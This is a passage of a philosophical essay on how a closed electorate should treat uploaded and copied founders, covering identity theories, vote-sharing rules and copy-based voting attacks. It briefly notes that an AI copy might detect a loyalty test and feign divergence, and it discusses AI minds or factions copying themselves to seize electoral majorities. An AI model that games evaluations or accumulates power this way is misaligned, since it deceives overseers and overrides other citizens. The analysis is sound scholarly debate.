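David Lewis's answer, in a 1976 paper, was that East and West were two people all along. Lewis treats a person as a collection of brief stages spread over time, specifically the largest collection whose stages are all suitably connected to one another. Boris's history contains two such collections, one ending in East and the other in West. They share every stage before the scan, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Philosophers call this multiple occupancy. The view respects transitivity because East and West are never the same person. "Boris" was a name for both of them, and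 both were founders. The same is true of Alma and her upload if both exist after a harmless scan.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, concedes that two people who share one mind can't want anything for themselves alone. The stage they share does the thinking for both, so it can't hope that East survives and be indifferent to West. The most it can want is "let us survive", which may mean that at least one of them should or that all should. Lewis thinks people have the weaker wish, that at least one survives. If the same goes for a permanent vote, Boris before the scan could hope only that "we" keep it, and a charter that let just one successor vote would satisfy that hope. West would probably still be unhappy if he were the one left out.

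Parfit accepted that neither East nor West is Boris but denied that this is as bad as dying. He argued that what people care about in survival is psychological connection and continuity, which he called relation R, and that Boris has this relation to both. Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" The core of his argument, as Thornley reports it, is that if East alone would have been a success, adding West cannot make the outcome a failure.

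Unlike identity, relation R can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, illustrate this with a faulty teleporter. A traveller whose favourite ice cream changes on the way clearly survives, while one who enters as Angela Merkel and comes out as Donald Trump does not. In some cases between these two, the question "Is it the same person?" has no answer even if we know everything that happened. Parfit called such questions empty. A roster of voters fits badly with this view because each person must be either on it or off it. Parfit's reasoning suggests that a charter should follow relation R, perhaps by dividing one vote among everyone who stands in that relation to the founder.

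Walker defends branching by distinguishing types from tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, the page contains twenty tokens of one type. The manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives in every good copy. Walker argues that a person likewise has a token identity, which depends on the body, and a type identity, which depends on psychology. Alma's upload is the same type as Alma but a new token. East and West are both the same type as Boris, but neither is the same token. If Alma lives through the scan, she is still the same type and the same token, so her claim is stronger than her upload's. In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), Walker adds that theories which forbid fission create serious problems for criminal punishment, and rejects Lewis's version of branching.

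Another comment on gwern's summary raises two objections. The first is that types are abstract, and it is surprising to hear that a person is an abstract object. The second is that nobody treats two human bodies as one person just because their minds are similar. Even founders who accept Walker's distinction still have to decide whether the roster lists types or individual instances, just as a library with ten copies of *Hamlet* can correctly catalogue one title or ten volumes. If the roster lists types, East and West both fall under "Boris", and the founders must still decide whether East and West share one ballot or cast two. If it lists instances, Boris's entry lapsed when the scan destroyed his brain.

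| Theory | One upload, original dead | Two equal uploads, original dead | Original alive with one upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological view (Olson) | Not the founder | Neither | The original |
| Psychological continuity without branching | The founder | Neither | Neither on the strict wording; the original on the milder one, if the brain counts |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | The founder, if close enough | Neither | The original |
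| Multiple occupancy (Lewis) | The founder | Both | Both |
| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | Has what matters | Neither is identical to the founder, but both have what matters | Both have what matters |
| Types and tokens (Walker) | Same type, new token | Both the same type, neither the same token | The original is the same type and token; the upload only the same type |

### Losing a vote because of somebody else

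Suppose the settlement adopts psychological continuity without branching, and East has voted as Boris for a year. A technician then finds the old scan and starts West on a machine East has never used. Under the strict wording, East stops being Boris and loses the vote once West starts, even though East's memories, opinions and conduct haven't changed.

Noonan traces the objection to Bernard Williams, who held that whether a later individual is the same as an earlier one can depend only on facts about those two. Noonan calls this the "only x and y" principle. Theories with a no-branching clause openly break it, as does Nozick's. Under Nozick's theory, Alma would probably remain the founder while she lived, since no upload is likely to be closer to her past self than she is. After her death, her upload's claim to be the founder would be less secure. If it had lived and changed for thirty years,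 a fresh upload from the original scan would resemble the woman who signed the charter much more closely than it did. Officials would have to weigh that resemblance against the older upload's unbroken history, and Nozick's theory does not fix the weights.

A rule of this kind also creates perverse incentives. Thornley remarks that a woman facing fission shouldn't expect to gain by bribing the surgeon to drop half her brain and so prevent a second successor. That seems right about survival, but if her vote depended on having no rival, the bribe would protect it. Her political opponents could remove her from the roll by stealing a scan of her and running it. They might need to run it for only a minute, unless the charter specified how long a rival must exist.

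A defender of these rules can fairly point out that the law often makes one person's entitlement depend on another's existence. For example, a nephew may inherit only if there is no daughter. The real defect of the rules is therefore not this dependence but the loss of the vote when two successors have equal claims. Two daughters would share the estate, but when East and West tie, nobody gets Boris's vote.

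### How many people signed the charter

Multiple occupancy avoids that outcome but makes the number of founders uncertain. If Boris eventually becomes ten minds, ten people signed on his line and the charter has 1,009 founders. If he dies before anyone scans him, it has 1,000. Nobody at the founding meeting could have known which number was correct. Noonan accepts this and adds that even Boris couldn't have known. Someone about to divide and someone who never will can't tell their situations apart, so neither can be certain that "I" refers to only one person.

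Lewis replied that when we count people at a particular time, we count two people as one if they share all their parts at that time, even if they are not strictly identical. The ten future Borises share one body on the day of the founding, so the correct count that day is 1,000.

Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, argue that this way of counting fails when a decision concerns more than one moment. Six people are about to share a pie. One slice gives its eater 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the last, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the six will be split into a hundred people next week, so by strict identity 105 people are already at the table. If the other five give that person their slices, they lose 160 units, while each of the hundred gains 31, for a total of 3,100. Anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, person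 by person, seems bound to give the whole pie to the person who will split, even though it will be eaten and forgotten before then. Lewis can say that only six people are present *now*. Briggs and Nolan answer that a moral theory should guide us in making the world better, not in making it better at one moment, and that this requires counting people across times.

They argue against a moral theory and do not discuss voting. Lewis's method suits an election better than it suits their pie example, because an election happens at a particular time. Boris has one ballot at every election before the scan, and his successors have ten at every election after it. But the settlement has then gained nine voters without admitting anybody or breaching the closure. Some provisions of a charter also apply across times, as a moral theory does. Suppose an amendment needs the consent of two-thirds of "those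 who signed". That is 667 people if the signers are counted on the day of signing, but 673 if they are counted by strict identity after Boris divides.

Briggs and Nolan suggest that people who want to maximise wellbeing might do better to add up the welfare of stages instead of persons, so that a shared stage counts once. The electoral equivalent would give one ballot to each mind running on polling day that has a founder's history. That is easy to administer, but it gives up any limit on how many voters one line of the roster can produce. (Multiple occupancy can also find several people in one very long life that never branches, which matters more for founders who enhance themselves.)

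### Whether a successor counts as a newcomer

A closed franchise depends on distinguishing existing members from additional people. Thornley examines a similar distinction in population ethics. Person-affecting views give less weight, or a different kind of weight, to the welfare of "extra" people, such as those who will exist only if we choose to create them. In Thornley's example, Anna can either live a life worth 80 units of welfare or split. If she splits, she has 70 units beforehand and her successors, Lefty and Righty, have 100 each afterwards. To apply a person-affecting view, we need a theory of identity to determine whether Lefty and Righty are extra people or Anna continued.

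Thornley considers six answers: both successors are extra, only Lefty is, only Righty is, each is half-extra, one is extra but it is indeterminate which, or neither is. Thornley doesn't mention electorates, so applying these answers to a voter roll is an inference. But the parallel is close, because "extra" corresponds to "newcomer" and the six answers cover the ways an official could enter East and West on the roll.

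Some of Thornley's reasons also apply to voting. Choosing only one successor is arbitrary, whether the choice is between Lefty and Righty or between East and West. Calling both Lefty and Righty extra ignores that Anna has everything that could matter in survival, and treating East and West as two strangers on the roster would make the same mistake about Boris. But the argument against half-extra does not apply to votes. Thornley imagines a split that leaves Anna with 10 units of welfare and each successor with 60. Counting the successors at half weight gives a total of 70, less than the 80 she would have had without splitting, although the split looks better for her. Halving undervalues the successors' welfare because two good lives contain more welfare than one. A political community has no reason to think that Boris's division should create more voting power, so giving East and West half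 a vote each takes away nothing that the founders had promised him.

Thornley argues that if neither successor counts as an extra person, person-affecting views face the same problems with making successors that rival views face with making new people. By the same reasoning, a community that closes its vote because outsiders might multiply faces a similar problem if it counts every successor as an existing member, since members could then multiply by making successors.

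### How much people disagree

Philosophers disagree about personal identity, so the founders could not settle the matter by asking them. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in autumn 2020, and 1,785 completed it. Of those who answered the question on personal identity, 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19% a biological view, and 15% a "further fact" view, which bases identity on something beyond the physical and psychological facts, such as a soul. Some other answer was given by 27% (respondents could choose more than one). Asked about a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, 35% said the traveller survives and 40% said the traveller dies.

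Fewer respondents thus accepted that a person survives the teleporter than accepted a psychological theory, which seems to imply survival. Some who hold a psychological theory presumably also require the psychology to continue in the same brain. The survey also asked part of the sample about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Just over a quarter called that survival and a little over half called it death, perhaps because uploading raises doubts about consciousness as well as identity. Bostrom and Shulman's comparison of uploading to waking from a coma is therefore a minority position among the philosophers who answered, and a panel of them would probably remove Alma from the roll.

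Laypeople's answers depend heavily on the details. In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) ran five online experiments to test whether people think one person can be two. In the first, participants imagined that scientists had made a perfect biological copy of them. When the original was still alive and the story described the copy from outside, 87% said that only the original was "you", 13% said both were, and nobody chose the copy alone.

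In the version closest to Alma's destructive upload, the scientists killed the original before the copy woke. Only 11% identified with the copy and another 13% with both. A separate group read the same story with a vivid account of waking up in the copy's body and feeling that one had just been in the original's. In that group 29% chose the copy and 32% chose both, so the share who identified with the copy, alone or together with the original, rose from 24% to 61%. A founders' assembly might vote very differently after hearing Alma's upload describe its first morning than after reading a technician's report.

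De Freitas and Rips also tested a split with no surviving original, as in the case of East and West. A man named Derek steps into a teleporter and comes out at two houses. When asked which of the two people was Derek, 62% of participants said both. Other participants were asked which of the two could get into bed with Derek's wife, and 57% still said both. In the last experiment, people tried to imagine being in both houses at once, and only 26% reported two simultaneous streams of consciousness. The rest imagined a single viewpoint that switched between the scenes, merged them or showed them side by side.

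De Freitas and Rips conclude that people do not really represent one person as two, whatever they answer. That may be right as psychology, but the answers matter more for a roster than the mental pictures behind them. A majority gave both successors the original's place even when the question concerned a privilege, and the drop from 62% to 57% is small. A marriage bed is an imperfect stand-in for a ballot, and the participants spent only a few minutes thinking about a stranger, with nothing at stake. Still, the public's two judgments, that a living original beats a copy and that equal successors both qualify, do not exactly match any row in the table. Walker's is the closest, if the roster lists types but an original token takes priority where there is one.

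### What a legal definition would settle

A lawyer may consider these theories unnecessary, since the founders could define "founder" without a theory of persons, just as legislatures set the voting age without a theory of maturity. They could provide that a living original always holds the vote, that a single upload takes it over when the original dies, and that equal successors draw lots. Some jurisdictions draw lots to break tied elections. Walker uses the lottery as a joke against the no-branching view, since no one thinks a draw could discover which copy of a play is the real *Hamlet*, but a draw can still decide who holds an office. Such a definition would tell officials what to do in every case in the table.

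Thornley offers, but does not rely on, an argument that seems to strengthen the case for stipulation. Questions of personal identity may be empty, as Parfit thought, so that we can only stipulate their answers, not discover them. If so, the founders' definition would not override any truth about who Boris is. But the argument's next step is that moral obligations cannot depend on the answer to an empty question, although legal rights can, as the voting age shows. The founders' promise to Boris is harder to classify as moral or legal. If they morally owed him a lasting vote, a definition that gives West nothing does not show that they have kept their promise to West, who remembers receiving it.

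Stipulation also leaves the founders to choose among definitions, and each can be abused. Walker proposes choosing a "public norm" of identity by its effects. Suppose the law ties persons to bodies. McCoy, who believes that he will survive replication, murders Hatfield and then steps into a machine that destroys him and builds a duplicate. The law has to record a murder and a suicide, and the duplicate goes free. Under a psychological norm the duplicate is guilty, so Walker prefers that norm. The same reader who questioned whether people are types saw that a psychological norm has a similar loophole. A killer who hates his victim enough could have his own memories and character altered after the crime, and the resulting person would legally be somebody else. A no-branching norm would let an offender escape by dividing. Noonan similarly argues that in a society where fission is common and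 people care more about their successors than about their own continued existence, punishing only the person who committed the crime would deter hardly anyone. In the settlement, though, an offender who escaped punishment by legally becoming somebody else would also give up the vote.

The timing of the definition matters too. Suppose the founders wait until Boris has divided before voting on whether to recognise both successors, and 499 of the 999 others are in favour. The motion needs 501 votes, so it passes only if East and West may vote on it. The assembly would therefore have to decide whether they are founders before holding the vote meant to settle that. A definition in the original charter avoids this circularity, and the people who vote on it don't yet know which of them will split.

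## Rules for dividing votes among a founder's copies

If the settlement recognises more than one of Boris's successors, it must also specify how much of a vote each one gets. Under some proposals, the total number of votes grows with the number of copies. Under others, called vote-sharing rules, a founder and all of that founder's copies together hold one vote. Vote-sharing rules differ in which of them cast that vote and what share each one gets.

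### A vote for every copy, or only for the original

The most generous rule gives each copy a full vote on grounds of equality. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) uses "person" for any being with the moral standing of an ordinary human, and lists the right to vote among the things a person normally deserves. He rejects the objection that AI systems cannot be persons if they can be duplicated, partly because it overrates uniqueness. If he is right, the existence of nine other copies does not make Boris's tenth copy any less a person.

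This rule rewards anyone who can afford to make copies. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from a longer paper, Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for the November elections. A reader of Armstrong's 2013 forum thread worried about people who multiply just before an election and merge again afterward. The full paper, Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, calls beings who can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters". They are a problem for any ethical system built on individual rights, because such rights require stable, countable individuals. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, concludes that one vote per em "works badly".

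A limit on copying would slow the problem but not solve it. Schwitzgebel points out that if each AI person could divide only once a year, their population could still grow a thousandfold in a decade, enough for Boris alone to outnumber the other founders.

The opposite rule gives the vote to the original and nothing to the copies. This keeps the roll at 1,000 without fractions, and it works well when scanning leaves a biological founder unharmed. Among uploads, there may be no original, as when technicians start all ten Borises from one file. The rule could also take the vote from a founder who never wanted a duplicate, because a computer normally moves a program to another machine by copying it and deleting the old version. Bostrom and Shulman think such a move can give a digital mind everything it wants from survival, but under a strict rule for originals, Alma's upload would lose its vote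 when the settlement replaced its server.

The charter could avoid this by requiring each founder to name, before copying, the one successor who will hold the vote. That is workable, but Boris's nine other successors would have to obey laws they could never vote on. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Shriya, an AI scientist who hates housework and might make a duplicate to do it for her. He argues that a stateless, voteless duplicate is not Shriya's equal.

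One reader of the 2013 thread reversed the rule to make it a penalty, so that anyone who made an illegal copy would forfeit their property and legal rights to the copy. Someone pointed out in reply that the threat would not deter an em about to copy itself, because it has no reason to care more about the original than about the copy.

### Equal shares and shares by branch

Shulman and Bostrom do not specify how copies should share their creator's vote. The simplest method is to divide it equally, so that if a founder becomes *n* minds, each has 1/*n* of a vote. If Boris becomes ten minds, each has a tenth, and the settlement's total never exceeds 1,000 votes. Unequal voting weights are already common. The online book *Plurality* notes that shareholders usually have one vote per share and that some federal bodies weight votes by population.

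Suppose Boris has become five minds, and they split three to two in favour of a motion. Each mind has 0.2 of a vote, so they add 0.6 in favour and 0.4 against. If the other 999 founders have split 500 to 499 in favour, the totals are 500.6 and 499.4. The motion has a majority but falls short of the 501 votes that the charter requires. A charter that allows fractional votes should therefore require more than half the votes instead of a whole number.

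Dividing votes is harder when copies make copies. Boris divides into East and West, and East then divides again. If the settlement halves a share at each split, West keeps 1/2, and East and the new copy have 1/4 each. If it instead gives equal shares to everyone who descends from Boris, each of the three has 1/3.

Inheritance lawyers face the same choice. Suppose a widow leaves one surviving child and two grandchildren by a child who died before her. A *per stirpes* rule ("by branch") gives the surviving child half the estate and each grandchild a quarter, while a *per capita* rule ("by head") gives each of the three a third. Either rule can be fair for an estate, because people rarely have children to increase their branch's share of an inheritance. But copies may be cheap enough that people would make them to increase their share of the votes.

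| What happens | Halving at each split (*per stirpes*) | Equal shares per founder (*per capita*) |
|---|---|---|
| Boris becomes East and West | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| East then makes one copy | West 1/2, East 1/4, the copy 1/4 | 1/3 each |
| East makes nine copies at once instead | West 1/2, East and the nine copies 1/20 each | 1/11 each |

If Boris's vote is divided equally among all his copies, and one of his two copies, East, makes nine more, East and his copies control 10/11 of the vote. The other copy, West, loses most of his influence through a decision he had no part in. Equal shares therefore prevent Boris from gaining extra votes in the assembly by copying himself, but they let East gain a larger share of Boris's vote that way. Halving prevents both, because a mind that divides can give away only its own share.

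The reader of the 2013 thread who wanted copies to share an existing vote identified the main advantage of halving. If copies start out with their maker's opinions, the political balance changes only when somebody's opinion does. Under equal shares, making a copy can also change the balance. If East supports a motion and West opposes it, they cancel out. Once East makes a copy, two-thirds of Boris's vote is in favour, although nobody has changed their mind.

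Under halving, officials need an accurate family tree of the copies, whereas equal shares require only a head count. The results of halving also depend on details with no moral importance. If Boris's first upload starts nine copies at once, each of the ten minds gets 1/10. If it starts them one after another, the first copy gets 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, until the ninth copy and the upload itself are left with 1/512 each. A founder could prevent this by fixing the shares in writing before the first copy runs, as people do in a will.

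A later commenter on LessWrong would leave even more to the copies. The state would issue each person one vote at birth, with identical twins receiving one each. An upload would inherit the vote if the scan destroyed the original, and otherwise the two would have to share it. Copies could let one of them hold the vote, divide it, or agree on how to cast it together, but copying would never add a vote. This suits copies who get on well, but the charter would need a default for those who don't. Halving the vote is the better default because no copy can use it to take votes from another.

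### One joint vote

Copies can also cast a single vote together. If Boris's five minds decide by majority and split three to two in favour, their whole vote counts in favour. The motion that got 500.6 votes under equal shares then gets 501 and passes.

This rule suits a roster, since each entry gets one ballot. It also has some support in how copies might live. Bostrom and Shulman think related instances of an AI may have some collective rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property. They note that the instances could be more like each other than a person is like their distant past self. Hanson calls all the em copies of one human a clan, and expects clans to act as units in politics, finance and legal liability. He also expects clans to discourage their members from arguing with each other, which would make a joint vote easier to reach but a poorer guide to what each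 copy thinks.

The group needs a way to decide. *Seeking socio-econo-political organizing methods*, a LessWrong post about how copies of one em could combine their predictions, lists several. One copy could overrule the others in a strict hierarchy, each copy could have one vote, votes could depend on how much time each copy had experienced, or the copies could bet against each other in a market. In an election, a hierarchy would give one copy the vote. Betting works for predictions because events show who was right, but no later event shows which copy was right about what the settlement should value. Majority voting, with a rule for ties, is the most natural choice.

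A joint vote can give each copy more influence than equal shares do. Suppose each of the five copies is as likely to favour a motion as to oppose it, independently of the others. A copy decides the joint vote when the other four split two to two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. It therefore has a 37.5% chance of controlling a whole vote, whereas equal shares would guarantee it control of a fifth of a vote.

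On their first day, the five copies would agree about nearly everything, so a joint vote would nearly always give the same result as equal shares. The results would differ more often as the copies' views diverged, and under a joint vote a lasting minority of two might lose every internal vote for a century. A rule could let the group divide its ballot, as Cosmos' *ADR 037* (2020) permits for blockchain accounts that represent several people, but a three-to-two split would then count as 0.6 and 0.4 of a vote, just as it does under equal shares.

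### Waiting periods and tests of divergence

Another suggestion from the 2013 thread was to give copies a vote after a moderate delay, so they have time to become different from their makers. Eighteen years seems excessive to Schwitzgebel, since the copies are mature adults from the start. He considers seven years, a typical wait for immigrants who apply for citizenship, but thinks this could still cause political chaos after a few election cycles. The delay gives the settlement warning, but every copy eventually gets a full vote.

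It also matters whether the charter measures the seven-year wait by the calendar or by the copy's own experience. If it used experience, a founder could run copies at a thousand times human speed and have qualified voters in about two and a half days. If it used the calendar, the founder could run copies at a thousandth of human speed. After seven years, each would have lived for about two and a half days and would hardly differ from its maker. This would be cheap, because Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. Storing a copy without running it would be cheaper still. A sensible charter would therefore require both seven calendar years and seven years of experience.

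The LessWrong commenter who would issue votes at birth sets a stricter standard. The commenter argues that the problem returns if anyone can make voters significantly faster, more cheaply or with more predictable opinions than by raising a child to eighteen. A waiting period deals with speed, but copying would still be cheaper than raising a child, and the maker could predict a copy's vote much better than a child's.

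A divergence test addresses predictability by giving a copy its own vote once it differs enough from its maker. One reader of the 2013 thread thought a required percentage of divergence would be too easy to hack. A founder could give the copies new hobbies, accents and childhood memories without changing their political loyalties.

Officials might test those loyalties in simulated elections. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on whether AI without feelings could count as a person in John Rawls's theory of justice, argues that researchers can test an artificial agent's commitments across many situations in ways that are impossible with humans. It suggests testing whether a system acts consistently in a democratic majority and in a minority. The paper acknowledges that a sophisticated system might notice the test and behave differently. A copy that wanted a vote would have a strong reason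 to notice the test and pretend to disagree with its maker.

A test of political opinion would be objectionable even if it were honest. No democracy denies a twin the vote because she agrees with her sister. Another reader of the thread argued that a government that requires new minds to vote differently from their makers might as well stop holding votes and set the policy itself.

A divergence test may also measure the wrong thing. Schwitzgebel imagines two duplicates who separated twenty years ago but have since kept virtually identical personalities and made similar decisions. He suggests that their separate lives and relationships may matter in themselves. Yet these duplicates would fail the test, which a copy could pass on its first day if its maker had scrambled its opinions.

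### Votes weighted by running speed

Perhaps digital minds' votes should be weighted by the speed at which they run. Schwitzgebel asks whether a mind that runs at a hundredth of human speed, and so has a hundredth of the thoughts, joys and suffering in a year, would deserve a hundredth of a vote. Hanson thinks speed-weighted voting seems feasible for ems, although it would require intrusive monitoring.

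His cost estimate suggests why speed weighting is attractive. If cost is proportional to speed, a mind at ten times human speed costs about as much to run as ten minds at human speed. Speed weighting gives both arrangements ten votes, so a founder gains no votes by replacing one fast mind with ten slower ones. A moral argument also supports speed weighting. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a fast founder lives with each law's consequences for subjectively longer than a slow one.

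A reader of the 2013 thread objected that if ems can convert money into speed, weighting votes by speed roughly means more power for the rich. If Alma's upload ran at a thousand times human speed and the other founders stayed biological, she would have 1,000 votes to their combined 999. Hanson expects that speed to be typical of working ems. He also expects ems who can no longer compete to retire at slow speeds, because slow speeds are very cheap. A retired founder who ran at a thousandth of human speed would have a thousandth of a vote.

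The settlement could limit the damage from speed weights by applying them only within each founder's single vote. If a founder had two copies, East and West, and East ran nine times as fast, East would hold 0.9 of the vote and West 0.1. The other founders would lose nothing, but West could recover his influence only by buying hardware, and East could then buy more.

Both versions depend on officials knowing how fast each mind runs. Because ems can change speed, officials would need to inspect the hardware all year, not just on polling day. Bostrom and Shulman propose searching private computers for crimes without exposing private information. A digital inspector would get full access, report whether it had found anything illegal, and then discard its memories of the search. Such an inspector could also report running speeds, if the founders trusted whoever built it.

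### When a copy is deleted

Any vote-sharing rule needs a provision for copies that stop running. Each of the five Borises has 0.2 of a vote. If somebody deletes one and its share is split equally among the rest, each survivor gains, because its share rises to 0.25. In the three-to-two dispute, deleting one of the minority would change the division of Boris's vote from 0.6 against 0.4 to 0.75 against 0.25. A joint vote creates a stronger incentive to delete copies, because the two losing copies could reverse the entire vote by deleting two of the three winners.

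Under halving, if a deleted copy's share returns to its closest relative, only that relative gains voting power. When West holds 1/2 of the vote and East and East's copy hold 1/4 each, deleting the copy raises East to 1/2 and leaves West at 1/2, so East still has a motive to delete it. Many legal systems prevent killers from inheriting from their victims, and the settlement could similarly deny the share to anyone responsible for the deletion. But investigators might struggle to tell which of several minds with the same passwords gave the order.

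The share could also lapse, so that no copy gains and everyone else's vote counts for very slightly more. This would be hard on founders who use temporary copies. Hanson expects such copies, which he calls spurs, to do most em work. A spur starts at the beginning of a workday and retires or ends by the close of that day. If a founder made one each morning, gave it half her remaining vote under the halving rule and lost that half each evening, she would have 1/1,024 of a vote after ten working days.

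A waiting period is useful for dividing one vote among copies, although it fails to limit the number of voters. The charter could provide that a copy takes no share of the founder's vote until it has run for a year, so short-lived copies (spurs) would not affect anyone's vote. Waiting would not create extra votes, because after a year a copy would only join a group that already shared one.

Backups make it less clear when a copy has died. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines that Shriya dies in a parachuting accident and is restored a week later from a five-month-old backup. She keeps her possessions, because this kind of death doesn't entitle others to inherit them. If the backup dated from her childhood, the loss would be much more like an ordinary death, and Schwitzgebel suggests that death may be a matter of degree.

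By the same reasoning, a deleted copy with a recent backup should keep its share of the vote until somebody restores it. The charter would need a deadline for restoring it, because otherwise part of Boris's vote could belong for centuries to a file that nobody intends to run.

### When minds fuse

If two copies of the same founder merge under halving, their shares can simply be added. East and East's copy each hold 1/4 of Boris's vote, so the merged mind holds 1/2, as East did before dividing. Under equal shares, the pair lose voting power by merging. They hold 2/3 between them while there are three minds, but the merged mind holds only 1/2, and West's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

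A merger of different founders is harder to handle. Suppose Alma and Boris, each still a single upload, become one mind that remembers both lives. The roster still lists two founders, but only one mind can claim their votes. Letting that mind cast both votes is consistent with a vote-sharing rule for copies, because the total number of votes stays the same in either case. But 501 founders could then merge into a single mind with a permanent majority. As separate people, they could already pass any ordinary motion by agreeing, but any one of them could change sides.

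Giving the merged mind only one vote discourages this concentration of power, since founders lose votes when they merge. But it creates a difficulty if the mind divides again. If its successors share one vote, Alma and Boris have permanently lost a vote by merging. If each successor gets a full vote, founders can merge between elections and separate before each one, so the penalty has little effect.

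Partial mergers cause the most trouble when a founder's copies jointly decide how to cast a single vote. Suppose Alma and Boris have five copies each, and one of hers merges with one of his. The merged mind belongs to both groups, so it could cast the deciding ballot in each and swing two full votes. Under fractional shares, each copy would hold 0.2 of a vote, so the merged mind would have 0.4.

### A whole person with a tenth of a vote

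The main objection to vote-sharing grows stronger with time. Thirty years after Boris divided, his ten successors have different homes, jobs and friends, and some have not spoken to each other for decades. Each pays taxes and obeys the settlement's laws but has a tenth of the vote of a neighbour who never copied himself. If they are persons in Schwitzgebel's sense, they normally deserve treatment as equals. Bostrom and Shulman's ontogeny principle also supports their claim. A copy could get a full vote only by absorbing the other nine, which is a terrible thing to require for political equality.

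The reply is that the limit removes the incentive to make copies for their votes. If ten copies had ten votes, people would make copies to win elections, and everyone's vote would lose value, including the copies' own. Under a vote-sharing rule, an extra copy adds nothing to the total. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether humans would accept such a limit if they could duplicate themselves. This test supports the reply, because people who did not know who would copy themselves most would all have reason to want protection against losing influence to copies.

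Boris's copies also have less to complain about than most people born into an arrangement they dislike. Each copy remembers choosing to divide and knowing the terms, whereas a child never agreed to its parents' bargains. This argument does not cover a copy made from a stolen scan, because Boris never agreed to share his vote with that copy and the copy never agreed to live without a vote.

Votes are also easier to divide than most things a citizen receives. In the 2013 thread, a reader said that a hundredth of a guaranteed minimum income might be too little to survive on. A settlement could make copies share a vote and still guarantee each of them full medical care, legal protection and freedom of speech.

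The incentive argument gives weaker support to a permanent limit. People would make copies to gain votes only if they could predict how the copies would vote, which is much harder after thirty years of separate life. If copying were also slow and expensive enough, an electorate that admitted new members could give such a copy a full vote, perhaps after the eighteen years a child has to wait. The settlement cannot do this without exceeding 1,000 votes. It would also have to explain the decision to Boris's daughter, who has lived there all her life but has no vote because the franchise is closed.

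## How founders could gain power by copying themselves

Vote-sharing rules put copies at a real disadvantage, so the founders would want to know how much harm the rules prevent. Suppose the settlement has no such rule, and each copy of a founder gets a full vote immediately. Suppose also that everybody votes, that a motion passes with more than half of the votes cast, and that copies vote as their makers do. The last assumption favors the copiers, but it is probably close to true on the first day of a copy's life.

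### How many copies a faction needs

Let *N* be the number of founders and *f* the number in a faction that wants control. If the faction makes *k* copies in all, it has *f* + *k* votes against its opponents' *N* − *f*, so it has a majority when *k* is greater than *N* − 2*f*. With 1,000 founders and a faction of 200, the 601st copy gives the faction 801 votes to 800.

Some decisions, such as amendments to the charter, may need a larger share of the vote, *q*. Copies enlarge the electorate as well as the faction, so the faction's share is (*f* + *k*)/(*N* + *k*). For this to reach *q*, *k* must be at least (*qN* − *f*)/(1 − *q*). The faction of 200 needs 1,400 copies for two-thirds of the vote and 2,200 for three-quarters. Its opponents always have 800 votes, so it needs twice as many (1,600) for two-thirds and three times as many (2,400) for three-quarters.

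If only the faction copies itself, and each member and copy makes one new copy per round, its votes grow from 200 to 400 and then to 800, which ties the other founders' 800. A third round gives it 1,600 votes, exactly two-thirds of the total. A single founder who doubles once a year has 512 votes after nine years and 1,024 after ten, against 999 for everyone else.

| Share of the vote needed | Copies needed by a faction of 200 | Rounds of doubling by the faction | Years for one founder doubling annually |
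|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 601 | 3 | 10 |
| Two-thirds | 1,400 | 3 | 11 |
| Three-quarters | 2,200 | 4 | 12 |
| Nine-tenths | 7,000 | 6 | 14 |

A supermajority requirement is therefore a weak defence. Raising the threshold from half to three-quarters delays a lone copier by two years.

The settlement's actual charter is even easier to exploit, because ordinary motions need only 501 votes, whatever the size of the electorate. The faction could reach that number with 301 copies. Its 800 opponents could still repeal whatever it passed, but the faction could then pass it again. Low turnout among the opponents would also help the faction. If only 70% of them voted, it would need 361 copies for a majority of the votes cast.

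### Copying before the count and merging after it

A founder's copies need to exist only while officials are counting. In *New in Draft*, Robo-Elon might also make his million duplicates the day before a census. If the country allots parliamentary seats by population, his district could gain seats even if no duplicate ever voted. The settlement has no districts, but any budget it divided by headcount would have the same weakness.

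One of Schwitzgebel's fission-fusion monsters could exploit this timing most fully by dividing into a million people, claiming a vote for each, and becoming one person again after the polls close. In the settlement, the 200 could make 601 copies on the last day of registration, pass their programme, and merge back into 200 people by the weekend. Their laws would remain in force even though the population had returned to 1,000. Merging would also save the cost of running the copies between elections and give them less time to develop their own opinions.

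Schwitzgebel argues that limits on copying and waiting periods only postpone the result, and the arithmetic supports him. A cap of one division a year holds off a lone founder for ten years but a faction of 200 for only three. If copies must also wait seven years before voting, the delays grow to seventeen and ten years.

He also considers making AI reproduction as slow and costly as human reproduction, where babies take a lot of expensive work and cannot have their own babies for at least 15 to 20 years. This would have a much larger effect. Suppose each mind can make one copy a year, but new copies must wait eighteen years before making their own. A lone founder would have only 19 minds after eighteen years and would need 49 years to outnumber the other 999 founders. If copies must also wait eighteen years to vote, the founder and their copies would gain a majority of votes after 67 years.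 Most political careers are shorter than that, but David could easily wait because his treatments have stopped his ageing.

In *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, Stone imagines a seventeen-year-old AI that has the rights of a natural-born American citizen and wants to be president. It makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, it is old enough to stand, the copies are old enough to vote, and it wins even if every human voter opposes it. Stone assumes that American courts would strike down any limit on an AI's right to reproduce, as they would a limit on how many children people of one race could have. If so, the only defence left would be to change the voting rules.

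### A race that nobody wins

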